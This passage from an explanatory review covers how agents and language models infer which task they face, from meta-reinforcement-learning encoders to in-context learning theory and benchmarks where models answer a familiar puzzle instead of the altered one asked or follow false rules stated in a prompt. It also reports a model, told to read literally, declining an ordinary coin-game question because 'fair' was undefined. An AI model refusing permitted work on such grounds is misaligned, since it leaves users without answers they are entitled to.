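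The benefit also tended to be greater where the collectors differed more from one another, as the theory predicts. The correlation was 0.75 for tasks inside the training range and 0.69 for tasks outside it, but with so few environments, neither was statistically significant.

### How much the inference improves

A higher score doesn't prove that the agent identified its task. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues checked the summaries directly by training simple models to predict the true speed, direction or other hidden variable from them. ER-TRL's summaries gave the smallest error with linear regression in five of the eight families, but the improvements were modest. For the ant's direction, the error was 0.455, against 0.490 for the best baseline, a difference of about two degrees if the labels are in radians. CSRO's summaries predicted the cheetah's speed more accurately than ER-TRL's, yet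 its agent scored lower. The researchers also didn't compare summaries of recorded data with summaries of the agent's own data, which is where the confusion arises.

*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) narrows the gap further on some tasks. It trains the encoder as part of a model that predicts what will happen next from past observations and actions. This encourages the encoder to learn how the task responds to an action rather than which actions the collector tended to take. The paper's method, MetaSTAR, also discourages the agent from taking actions that are rare in the recordings. The paper compares MetaSTAR with FOCAL, CSRO, UNICORN and CORRO, another method that learns by contrasting tasks. The table shows average returns for MetaSTAR and UNICORN. "Sparse" tasks give reward only near the goal or target.

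| Environment | UNICORN, recorded | UNICORN, own | MetaSTAR, recorded | MetaSTAR, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, direction | 210 | 140 | 236 | 230 |
| Cheetah, target speed | −32 | −56 | −33 | −60 |
| Hopper, varied physics | 296 | 289 | 276 | 279 |
| Walker, varied physics | 103 | 117 | 140 | 139 |
| Point robot, sparse | 40 | 6 | 42 | 21 |
| Cheetah, sparse | 238 | 212 | 296 | 260 |
| Hopper, sparse | 85 | 81 | 90 | 89 |
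| Walker, sparse | 75 | 74 | 81 | 82 |

MetaSTAR's score on the ant barely fell when it collected its own data, and the next best method, CORRO, scored 149. This is good evidence that MetaSTAR infers the task better, at least within the training range. Its score on the point robot still fell by half, perhaps because the rewards there are so sparse. In a separate test on directions outside the training range, MetaSTAR scored 59 on the ant, compared with 269 on familiar directions.

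Inferring the task is still a major source of error. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026) compared a model using inferred summaries with one given the true task. In most of their experiments, the difference between the two was larger than the errors from simplifying the state or modelling the physics, even though training the encoder on predictions several steps ahead had reduced all three errors.

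A correct summary may still not be enough. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that a task outside the training range should produce a summary outside the range seen in training, which the policy has never practised with. Their method, PLATO, trains the encoder as CSRO does but also creates new summaries by pushing existing ones outwards from the centre of the training tasks. The policy practises on short imagined episodes for these new summaries and gives less weight to steps on which several learned models disagree.

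PLATO had the highest average return outside the training range in all eight families that Jeong and colleagues tested. It scored 649 against CSRO's 361 on the walker with varied friction, and 139 against −17 on the ant with varied direction. PLATO and CSRO train the encoder the same way, so most of this gain probably comes from how the policy uses the summary. In the same tests, ER-TRL beat the other four baselines in only two families, both with the walker, so its earlier lead seems to depend on details of the setup.

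These results suggest that the remedies improve inference, by a lot on some tasks, but don't fully restore it. Part of the extra reward comes from better policies.

### When the encoder changes while the policy is learning

Improving the encoder can itself cause trouble. Most of these methods update the encoder and the policy in turn, so the policy has to learn from summaries whose meaning keeps changing. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scrutinize What We Ignore*, call this task representation shift. They show that one round of updates changes the expected return by at least

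$$\epsilon - C\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,2|z_2 - z^*| + |z_2 - z_1|\,\big]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the gain the new policy would bring with an ideal encoder, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the summaries before and after the update, and $z^*$ is the ideal summary. The constant $C$ is larger when the policy is more sensitive to its summary. Earlier analyses left out the last term, the size of the change. Because of this term, an update that brings the summary closer to the ideal can still remove the guarantee that the agent improves. The formula describes the worst case, so a large change doesn't always do harm.

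Zhang and colleagues tested this on simulated walking robots and robot arms, using three ways of training the encoder. The usual schedule of one encoder update per policy update never gave the best final result. Updating the encoder once every two or three policy updates beat that schedule more often than updating it two or three times per policy update did. The encoder received recorded data in all of these tests, so the harm is separate from any confusion between the task and the collector.

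Freezing the encoder would remove the shift altogether, but when Zhang and colleagues trained one in advance and froze it, the ant did clearly worse. The encoder's mistakes were then permanent. ReDA also freezes its encoder before training the policy, and does well, perhaps because the confusing data have already corrected the worst mistakes. Researchers often plot the summaries to show that an encoder separates tasks, but Zhang and colleagues found that these plots were a poor guide to performance. Some agents with untidy clusters earned more reward than agents with neat ones.

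## Transformers that take a few examples for the wrong task

Language models infer tasks too, often from a few worked examples in the user's prompt. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 an English question about the colour of an apple, then its Korean translation, then an English question about the colour of a banana. The example called for a translation, so GPT-3.5 should have translated the banana question into Korean. Instead, it answered the question, writing in Korean that bananas are yellow.

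The example evidently had some effect, because GPT-3.5 answered in Korean, but it still did the wrong task. Lin and Lee attribute the error to both inputs being questions, which made the task look like question answering. OpenAI had also trained GPT-3.5 to answer users' questions, so it may have been inclined to answer regardless of the example. We can't distinguish between these explanations from a single prompt.

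In-context learning is when a model picks up a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Researchers disagree about how much learning this involves.

### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Xie and colleagues (2022) proposed that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference. Pretraining text mixes many kinds of document, and a model predicts the next word better if it can infer which kind it is processing. When a user supplies examples, the model infers in the same way which of its training tasks they come from. On this account, the model uses the examples to identify a task it already knows and learns nothing new from them, much as a tee shot helped the golfing robot choose among four holes.

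Other researchers think that models also learn new rules from the examples. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task learning and distinguish it from task recognition, which uses the inputs and the labels but not how they pair up. Film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" suggest sentiment classification even if half the labels are wrong. Task learning depends on the pairs. To measure the two abilities separately, Pan and colleagues changed the labels in the examples.

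| Labels in the examples | What the model can use |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | Recognition and learning |
| Real labels assigned at random | Recognition only, because the pairs contain no information |
| Numbers or letters that consistently replace the real labels, with no instructions | Learning only, because nothing names the task |

The test used 16 classification datasets and three families of language models from 2020 to 2023 (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT). With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight examples, scored about 10 percentage points above guessing. With numbers as labels, small models did poorly, but large ones improved steadily with more examples. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with numbers as with correct labels.

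Recognising a task from examples with random labels is useful when the model picks the right task. But a model that can do this can also keep applying a familiar task when the examples contradict it, which is a problem if that task is wrong.

Later work supports treating the two abilities as distinct. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) assigns them to different attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions in the text, and tests this by disabling each group of heads. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities through the training of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. One ability often improved while the other got worse. Models with less of this competition tended to be better at in-context learning by the end of training,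 with a correlation of −0.59, and larger models generally had less of it.

### Why a few examples can be worse than none

On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Lin and Lee call this pattern early ascent, because the error rises before it falls. Xie and colleagues had attributed the initial rise to the unfamiliar format of a prompt with examples. Lin and Lee suggest instead that the first few examples lead the model to infer the wrong task.

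They work it out for a model trained on simple numerical tasks. Each task has a typical input $\mu$ and a rule $w$, and the label is $w \cdot x$ plus noise. The tasks come in clusters, each with its own centre. Lin and Lee assume that the model predicts as well as anyone could who knew the clusters. Its prediction for a new input $x$ is then

$$\hat{y} = x \cdot \sum_m \tilde{\pi}_m \tilde{w}_m$$

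where $\tilde{\pi}_m$ is the weight on cluster $m$ after the examples, and $\tilde{w}_m$ is the rule at that cluster's updated centre. Examples change the prediction in two ways. Reweighting moves belief from one cluster to another, while shifting moves the centres themselves towards the rule in the examples. When the tasks within each cluster are similar, reweighting has more effect at first and produces task recognition, which Lin and Lee call task retrieval. With many examples, shifting takes over and produces task learning.

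The simplest case has two equally common clusters. In cluster A, inputs centre on +1 and the rule is to multiply by about −1. In cluster B, inputs centre on −1 and the rule is to multiply by about +1. In the actual task, inputs centre on +1 and the rule is to multiply by +1, so the inputs resemble cluster A's but the rule matches cluster B's. The standard deviation is 1 for the inputs and 2 for the noise in the training labels.

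An average input adds 2 to the log odds of A over B. Its label subtracts only 1, because the training labels were so noisy that even a label with the wrong sign is not very unlikely under A. Each example therefore adds about 1 to the log odds of A, the cluster with the wrong rule, multiplying its odds by about 2.7.

With no examples, the new input alone favours A, and the average squared error is about 7.2. A model that relied entirely on A's original centre would have an error of 8, so the first few examples push the error up towards that figure. Meanwhile, A's centre shifts slowly, because the rules within each cluster have a standard deviation of only 0.05 and the model needs a lot of evidence to move far from the centre. The table applies Lin and Lee's formulas to average inputs.

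| Examples | Rule at A's centre | Squared error when relying on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 8 |
| 32 | −0.92 | 7.4 |
| 200 | −0.60 | 5.1 |
| 800 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 3,200 | +0.60 | 0.3 |

The error returns to its starting level after about 40 examples. Cluster A keeps nearly all the weight in every later row of the table, so the model reaches a good answer by adjusting the wrong cluster until it fits, without ever identifying the cluster with the right rule. The golfing robot couldn't recover this way because its four holes had fixed distances.

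Lin and Lee also prove a general theorem about early ascent. It applies to an optimal predictor trained on clusters of linear tasks and then given examples whose labels have no noise. It has three conditions:

- The misleading cluster is the one that fits the examples best on average, counting both inputs and labels.
- Relying only on that cluster's central rule would give a larger expected error than the model has with no examples.
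- The tasks within each cluster vary little enough compared with the noise in the training data.

If all three conditions hold, there is some number of examples at which the expected error is higher than with none. The measure of fit in the first is, apart from a constant, the divergence that determined which hole the golfing robot settled on. The theorem doesn't give the peak error or the number of examples at which it occurs. A separate bound shows that the error eventually falls roughly with the square of the number of examples.

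In the two-cluster case, the error occurs partly because neither cluster combines A's inputs with B's rule. The examples are also misleading, because their inputs are stronger evidence for A than their labels are for B.

### GPT-4 and an altered addition rule

Lin and Lee looked for the same two stages in GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They gave it sums of two-digit numbers with a question mark in place of the plus sign. Every example answer was one more than the true sum, so 48 and 73 gave 122. They checked whether GPT-4's next answer fit ordinary addition or the altered rule. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two, since no answer can fit both rules.

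| Examples | Error on ordinary addition | Error on the altered rule | Answers that fit neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 36.2% | 98.3% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 95.9% | 29.8% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 60.5% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 24.4% | 3.7% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 16.8% | 1.9% |

With two examples, GPT-4 gave the ordinary sum 66% of the time and followed the altered rule 4% of the time, although both examples contradicted ordinary addition. In one prompt, the examples were 48 and 73 giving 122, and 78 and 80 giving 159. GPT-4 then answered 54, the ordinary sum, for 21 and 33. With 16 examples, it followed the altered rule 83% of the time.

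In the first row, where GPT-4 was given no examples, it often replied that the examples were missing, which counted as an error on both rules. Some of the drop from 75.0% to 36.2% therefore came from GPT-4 starting to give numerical answers. The later rise is harder to explain without a change of rule, because the altered answers increased as the ordinary ones decreased.

Sticking with ordinary addition after one example may be sensible, because a single sum that is off by one is more likely to be a slip than a new operation. Two slips of the same size in the same direction are much less likely, so GPT-4 either started with a very strong belief in addition or gave the examples too little weight. These results don't show which. Language models make a similar mistake when someone alters a well-known puzzle and they answer the original version.

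The same process can also make a model abandon a task that it has recognised correctly. Min and colleagues (2022) found that random labels did little harm with up to 32 examples. Lin and Lee predicted that random labels would do harm with more examples, once the model began to learn from the labels. They tested this on five classification datasets, using GPT-4 and open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. The error with random labels eventually rose, much earlier than it did with correct labels. Adding examples therefore helps a model correct a wrong guess about its task only if they are labelled correctly.

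### Choosing among families of functions

Nobody has a full list of the tasks in a language model's training text, so it is hard to tell whether the task in a prompt is new to the model. Researchers avoid this problem by training small transformers on mathematical functions they choose. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs from one function, and the model has to predict the next output.

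*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) first tested whether a transformer can identify which of two families a function comes from. Both families were linear functions of 20 inputs, but in one every input mattered and in the other only two did. A model trained on both families did almost as well on each as a model trained on that family alone, so having to identify the family reduced its performance very little.

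They then trained a model on straight lines and waves. It predicted well when the examples came from either family. When they came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were reasonable if one part dominated. If both parts contributed substantially, the predictions were erratic and fitted neither the sum nor the examples. The model also failed on waves with frequencies far outside the usual training range, even though about 100 of its billion training examples had such frequencies.

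A model that knows two functions can still have difficulty with a weighted sum of them, because training on a mixture of tasks only requires it to recognise which family a prompt belongs to, not to combine families within one prompt. Simulated robots had similar difficulty with speeds between those used in training, until their designers added blended tasks.

In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained separate models on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, then tested each on the other two families. Given enough examples in context, each model's error approached that of the best fit from its own training family. For example, the model trained on linear functions behaved roughly as if it were fitting a straight line to quadratic data. More examples improved the fit but did not lead the model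 to switch to a curve.

A model trained on all three families did about as well on unfamiliar functions as the best of the three separate models. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for low test error. Using Lin and Lee's clusters, they prove that, under mild conditions, the labels favour whichever training function has the lower error on the examples. Similarity of inputs also affects the weights. If the function with lower error also has more similar inputs, its weight rises relative to the other's. When the two influences conflict, the wrong function can gain weight, as cluster A did.

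These results raise doubts about what Pan and colleagues measured with number labels. Wang and colleagues trained models to compute a linear function and then find the matching label among the examples. With enough variety in training, the models handled labels they had never seen, but they failed when the underlying function was quadratic, even though the correct label was in the prompt. A language model that classifies reviews as "0" or "1" may likewise recognise sentiment as usual and copy the label from a similar review. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning could be an advanced form of recognition.

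Wang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, an open language model from 2024. One task asked for the opposite of a word, spelled backwards. For "hot", the right answer would be "dloc", but the model tended to reverse the given word, which would give "toh". They attribute this to a preference for a more familiar task, but it could also be a lack of skill, because reversing the given word takes one step and the correct answer takes two. In another test, they used a random rule to assign words to ten labels, and the model scored close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when the same word and its label appeared earlier in the prompt. A smaller model trained on the random rules did well, so the task could be learned, but Llama-3-8B did not learn it from examples alone.

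### How wide the training tasks have to be

Some models do learn to handle tasks outside their training range. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for the point where this begins. Each task was a linear function whose ten weights they treated as an arrow of length 1 in ten-dimensional space. They trained each transformer on arrows within some angle of a fixed direction and tested it on arrows pointing anywhere. An angle of 180 degrees covers every possible task.

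Models trained on a range narrower than about 120 degrees did well only on tasks from that range, although those trained on 45 degrees or more had some success outside it. Models trained on wider ranges did about equally well on tasks in every direction. Label noise raised the threshold to about 135 degrees. It stayed near 120 when Goddard and colleagues varied the number of weights or layers.

In ten dimensions, about 94% of the possible tasks lie within 120 degrees of the central direction, so the models missed only a small part of the space in training. The result is still substantial, because with three weights the same angle covers only 75% of the tasks, and the change occurred at about the same place. The hardest test tasks were also far from the training range. For a task 175 degrees from the central direction, the closest task in that range is 55 degrees away. Using it would give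 a squared error of about 0.85, and the models' error was much lower.

Both the number and the range of training tasks mattered. Models trained on too few tasks fitted those tasks and failed on new ones, even inside the training range. Models trained on many similar tasks handled new ones inside that range but not outside it. Only models trained on many varied tasks did well both inside and outside their training range.

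Goddard and colleagues tested a different kind of unfamiliar task from Wang and colleagues, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. Every task in Goddard and colleagues' main experiment was linear, so a general method for fitting linear functions would work on all of them, but it wouldn't help with a quadratic function. The models' success on linear tasks also had a drawback. Models trained on a narrow range beat the standard method of fitting a line when they had few examples, because their training had limited the possible answers to that range. Models trained on a wide range lost most of this advantage.

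Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, study a less abrupt kind of limit, in which a task is possible under the training distribution but rare. They assume an optimal Bayesian predictor and bound the average difference $D$ between the tasks it infers and the true task $\theta^*$ after $T$ observations:

$$\mathbb{E}[D] \le \frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\log\left(1/\pi(\theta^*)\right)}{T} + O\!\left(\frac{\log T}{T}\right)$$

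Here $\pi(\theta^*)$ is how densely the training tasks cover the true task, and $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how the measure treats differences. The last term hardly depends on the training tasks. The predictor may need more examples the rarer the true task was in training.

The shape of the training distribution has a large effect on rare tasks. Suppose a single number defines each task, and the true task is 10 standard deviations from the average. The logarithm in the bound is 50.9 if the training tasks follow a normal distribution, but only 9.7 if they follow a Student's t with three degrees of freedom and the same spread, a heavy-tailed distribution in which extreme tasks are more common. The normal case therefore needs about five times as many examples to reduce this term to the same size. If the training distribution gives no probability to the true task or anything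 near it, the error may not vanish, no matter how many examples there are.

Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on linear regression tasks drawn from several distributions. The transformers trained on lighter-tailed distributions did best on tasks close to the training average, and those trained on heavier-tailed distributions did best on distant tasks. The advantage of heavy tails disappeared when there were few training tasks, as their theory predicts, because rare tasks vary so much that a small sample represents them poorly. Adding a few unusual tasks to the training data may therefore help little unless there are enough tasks overall.

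### Whether the inference is really Bayesian

Lin and Lee's theorem and Azizian and Hasan's bound both assume an optimal Bayesian predictor. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) argue in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that language models don't behave like one. They test the martingale property, a requirement that applies when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of heads on the next coin toss. Its forecast for the toss after that must still be 70% when averaged over the possible results of the next toss, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Otherwise its forecast would drift on average without any new information. They found that language models violated this property, and that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires.

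The altered addition results don't look very Bayesian either. If every example were equally informative, Bayes' rule would change the odds by the same factor each time. But the odds of an ordinary answer over an altered one fell by a factor of about 3.5 per example between two and four examples, and by only about 1.05 per example between eight and sixteen. This is weak evidence, because the percentages combine answers to many prompts and don't directly measure GPT-4's belief on any one of them.

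Goddard and colleagues' results count against the narrower claim that transformers act like Bayesian predictors that give no probability to tasks outside the training range. Such a predictor could never infer one of those tasks, yet their transformers handled them well. The transformers could still be approximately Bayesian with a broader starting belief than their training data justified. Goddard and colleagues leave open what that belief would look like.

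There is also evidence for the Bayesian account. Lin and Lee trained a ten-layer transformer on their clustered tasks, and its predictions were close to optimal, though the gap grew as they added clusters and dimensions. Azizian and Hasan cite several other studies with similar results. These models were trained on artificial data with a known distribution, which is far simpler than the text language models learn from.

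Bayesian inference probably describes small transformers on well-covered tasks quite closely and large language models only loosely. Lin and Lee's explanation of early ascent can still hold. It requires familiar inputs to initially favour a wrong task more strongly than the labels count against it, and a model could behave that way without following Bayes' rule exactly. But the theorem then can't be used to predict when a language model's error will peak, and there is less reason to expect that more examples will always correct the mistake.

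### Newer models that follow a false rule

GPT-4's early mistake was to keep a familiar rule when the examples called for another. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2026 models made many errors of the opposite kind, by following false rules given in the prompt. Its benchmark, FakeContext-Bench, has 3,500 prompts based on 700 false rules in subjects such as physics, history and statistics. Each prompt states a false rule, gives several examples that follow it and then asks a question whose real answer differs from the one the rule gives. The wording suggests that the rule is, for example, someone's personal theory, but doesn't call it false or tell the model to ignore it. Li and colleagues count the real answer as correct.

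| Model | Real answer | Answer under the false rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6% | 40.4% | 10.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3% | 49.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2% | 53.2% | 7.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.4% | 54.5% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4% | 56.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 81.9% | 5.2% |

Li and colleagues removed parts of the prompts for Qwen3, a family of open models, to find out how much the examples contributed. They measured the share of real answers among answers that fitted either rule. Removing the examples raised this share by 29.8 percentage points on average, while removing only the statement of the rule raised it by 7.5. Larger models were better at ordinary in-context learning but no better at resisting false rules. From the smallest model to one with 14 billion parameters, accuracy on an ordinary benchmark rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, while the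 share of real answers fell from 27.6% to 24.1%.

Some of these answers are arguably not mistakes. Someone who gives several examples of a rule and then asks another question may well want the model to apply the rule, even if the rule is false. The models evidently inferred the rule, so only whether the user wants it applied is uncertain. The benchmark uses hints in the wording to decide this, and people might disagree about some of them. Still, the results show that these models often give consistent examples more weight than such hints.

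Similarly, *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn new knowledge from long documents, found that models that solved more tasks tended to ignore the supplied material less often, but that all models frequently misused it.

Li and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with further training. They paired prompts in which the examples' rule applied with prompts in which it didn't, and trained models to answer both correctly. Across four open models, the training raised accuracy on ordinary in-context learning by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the share of real answers on FakeContext-Bench by 9.2. Two older methods that train models to rely more on examples could make them worse at ignoring false rules, by up to 15 points. The new training prompts closely resemble those in the benchmark, so the gain may be smaller when a prompt gives different clues about whether its rule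 applies.

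## Language models that answer a familiar puzzle instead of the one asked

A few worked examples can leave it unclear which task they illustrate. A puzzle written out in full should be clear, but models sometimes answer a better-known puzzle that resembles it. In one puzzle that models misread this way, a boat that can travel at 15 km/h in still water drifts for 8 hours from A down to B on a current of 3 km/h. How long will it take to sail back?

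*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model at the time, on a puzzle that asks how long a boat takes to return after drifting downstream for 8 hours. A drifting boat moves only as fast as the water, here 3 km/h, so it covers 24 km. It returns against the current at 12 km/h, which takes 2 hours. o1 answered 12 hours, which is the right answer to a common school exercise in which the boat sails downstream at 18 km/h for 8 hours and covers 144 km. The published summary of o1's reasoning includes the 8 hours but not the drifting.

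### Riddles with the trick removed

In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The traditional explanation is that his horse is called Sunday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the second Sunday to Monday, which leaves nothing to explain, and alters 29 other riddles in the same way.

Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, with a one-sentence explanation every time. A hundred people answered six questions each, three of each kind. For every answer, the researchers recorded whether it was correct and whether it relied on a trick, such as wordplay, or took the question literally. A language model coded the models' answers, and its coding agreed well with a human coder's on a sample.

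| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models, correct | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People, correct | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Models, relied on a trick | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People, relied on a trick | 63.3% | 11.6% |

The models responded to the new wording, but much less than people did. Of their wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% relied on a trick. People more often made the opposite mistake, and 57.6% of their wrong answers to genuine riddles were too literal.

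The comparison may overstate how much better people are at this. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, but these were only eight of 600, so most participants had no remembered solution to mislead them. Each person also saw both kinds of question and could notice that some had no trick, while the models received each question separately.

The next table compares the models. The figures for relying on a trick are estimates adjusted for differences between riddles. The last column comes from a memorisation check in which each model received the first 40% of a genuine riddle and had to continue it word for word.

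| Model | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Relied on a trick in altered riddles | Genuine riddles reproduced almost exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 3.4% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 37.3% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 41.8% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 36.0% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 63.3% | 30% |
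| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 58.5% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 63.7% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 77.8% | 43% |

Models that could recite more riddles also solved more of the genuine ones, with a correlation of 0.88. When a model remembered a particular riddle better, it was more likely to solve that riddle but less likely to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the genuine riddle and by 0.76 for the altered one, which would lower a 50% chance of solving the altered riddle to about 43%.

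This is good evidence that remembered answers cause some of the errors, but the effect is too small to explain most of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the same number of riddles but came first and last on the altered ones, so a model can memorise a riddle and still answer the altered version correctly. Qwen3.5 reproduced only one of the 30 riddles almost exactly, yet its answers still relied on a trick in about 42% of the altered ones. The style of a riddle may have been enough to prompt a trick answer without the model recalling a particular one, although a model can also have memorised an answer without being able to recite the question.

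### Logic puzzles with a changed condition

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and tested eleven models. The leading models solved almost all the originals. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Five small open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%.

In one variant, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the usual riddle, the lions have gone without food for years and must be dead. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all chose the lions and explained that they would be dead or too weak to attack. The answer key gives the room with the fires, apparently because they are in fireplaces, which is debatable. But lions easily survive three days without food,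 so the models' explanation fits only the usual riddle, which makes it better evidence of recall than a wrong answer alone.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues split the small models' answers into steps and classified each one to find where the reasoning went wrong. Roughly half the steps were sound. Among the steps that started from a faulty premise, the most common fault was insufficient evidence (24–27%, depending on the model), followed by an assumption the puzzle didn't support (21–23%). Only 18–22% misstated the puzzle's own facts, which is the fault one would most expect from a model answering a different puzzle. Many of these failures may therefore be ordinary bad reasoning. The breakdown is rough because it covers only 50 answers and the automatic classifier agreed with human judges 71% of the time.

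The researchers also wrote a prompt to prevent these errors. They instructed models to read the problem twice, check every step and avoid memorised solutions, unstated assumptions and "standard" interpretations. They also allowed models to reply that information was missing. The prompt raised the small models' scores by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, but four of the five still scored below 40%.

### The typing-error defence

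In another variant, three ants on the corners of a triangle all "randomly pick the clockwise direction" and start walking. The question is how likely two of them are to collide head-on. The probability is zero, because they all walk clockwise. The models answered 3/4, which is correct for the original puzzle, where each ant picks its direction at random. One model wrote that it was reading "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction".

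That reading is understandable, because the phrase is odd and looks like a slip. Many users make mistakes, and it often helps to answer the question they probably meant. Suppose that out of every 1,000 people who send the boat exercise, 999 want the ordinary version and one means a drifting boat. If one of those 999 writes "drifting" by accident, about half of all messages with that word contain a mistake. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model could favour the original puzzle without ignoring any evidence.

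If the defence is right, models should do much better when told the wording is deliberate. Yan and colleagues tested this with 158 pairs of simple problems in Chinese, each pairing a well-known problem with a version containing a small but crucial change. They ran the problems with and without an added guarantee that the problem was correct and an instruction to follow its literal meaning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

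| Model | Original | Altered | Original, with instruction | Altered, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 86.1% | 26.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 86.2% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9% | 20.9% | 44.4% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 79.0% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% | 72.4% | 35.4% |

Without the instruction, scores on altered problems were 52 points lower on average across all the models. The instruction raised them by about 5 points, and o1 gained the most, 11 points. If the instruction fully removed the suspicion of a typing error, that suspicion explains only about a tenth of the drop.

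The instruction also lowered scores on the original problems by 3.2 points on average, and by 37 points for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Some models became too literal. When a problem asked whether a coin game was fair, Gemini replied that it couldn't answer because the problem didn't define "fair". A general instruction to read literally is a poor remedy because it can worsen answers to ordinary questions.

But a model might not believe the guarantee, so a better test is to make the change too explicit to be a slip. Another altered problem asks when two cars will meet if they start 300 km apart and drive away from each other. They never will, but o1 missed this. Yan and colleagues then tried an English version in which the eastern car drives east and the western car drives west. That wording is hard to explain as a typing error, and o1 still got it wrong. In the boat problem, however, o1 did notice the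 change when the prompt used both "floating" and "drifting", though either word alone had failed. These are single cases, but they suggest that repeating a condition helps only sometimes.

Examples helped somewhat more. Across nine of the main models, showing five other altered problems with their answers raised scores by 10.3 points on average. Showing the original version of the same problem, together with the literal instruction, raised them by 12.5 points. o1 had the best result, 49.4%, far below the 86.1% it scored on the originals.

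The models did worst on the 32 altered problems that had no solution, where the right response was to say so. No model scored above 14%. With the literal instruction and one example of an unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 rose from 13.1% to 58.1%, but DeepSeek-R1 only from 3.1% to 11.3%. Most of GPT-4.5's failures therefore seem to come from a default of treating every problem as solvable, which the prompt could override.

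A more general objection to tests of this kind comes from *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* (2026), which re-examines a separate claim, that language models understand simple statements less well than people. It argues that the earlier work overestimated people and underestimated models, and that both people and weaker models had particular trouble with questions that invited reasonable inferences. Some altered puzzles, such as the one about ants, also invite such inferences, but mistakes on the puzzle about two cars driving apart are harder to excuse in this way.

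### Conditions that models notice and then drop

A model could fail an altered puzzle because it misses the change or because it notices the change and ignores it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these causes in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. They altered 84 competition maths problems and wrote 80 simplified versions of well-known puzzles. They then had a language model read the start of each answer and judge whether the answer showed an understanding of the problem's conditions.

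One puzzle is based on Fibonacci's rabbits, which multiply every month, but its rabbits are permanently infertile, so the population never changes. A reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, dismissed this reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the usual growth. Another problem included an explicit statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated that statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

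Some models can run with or without extended reasoning, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The table gives results on the simplified puzzles. "Correct" is the share of right answers among responses in which the model had taken in the puzzle's conditions.

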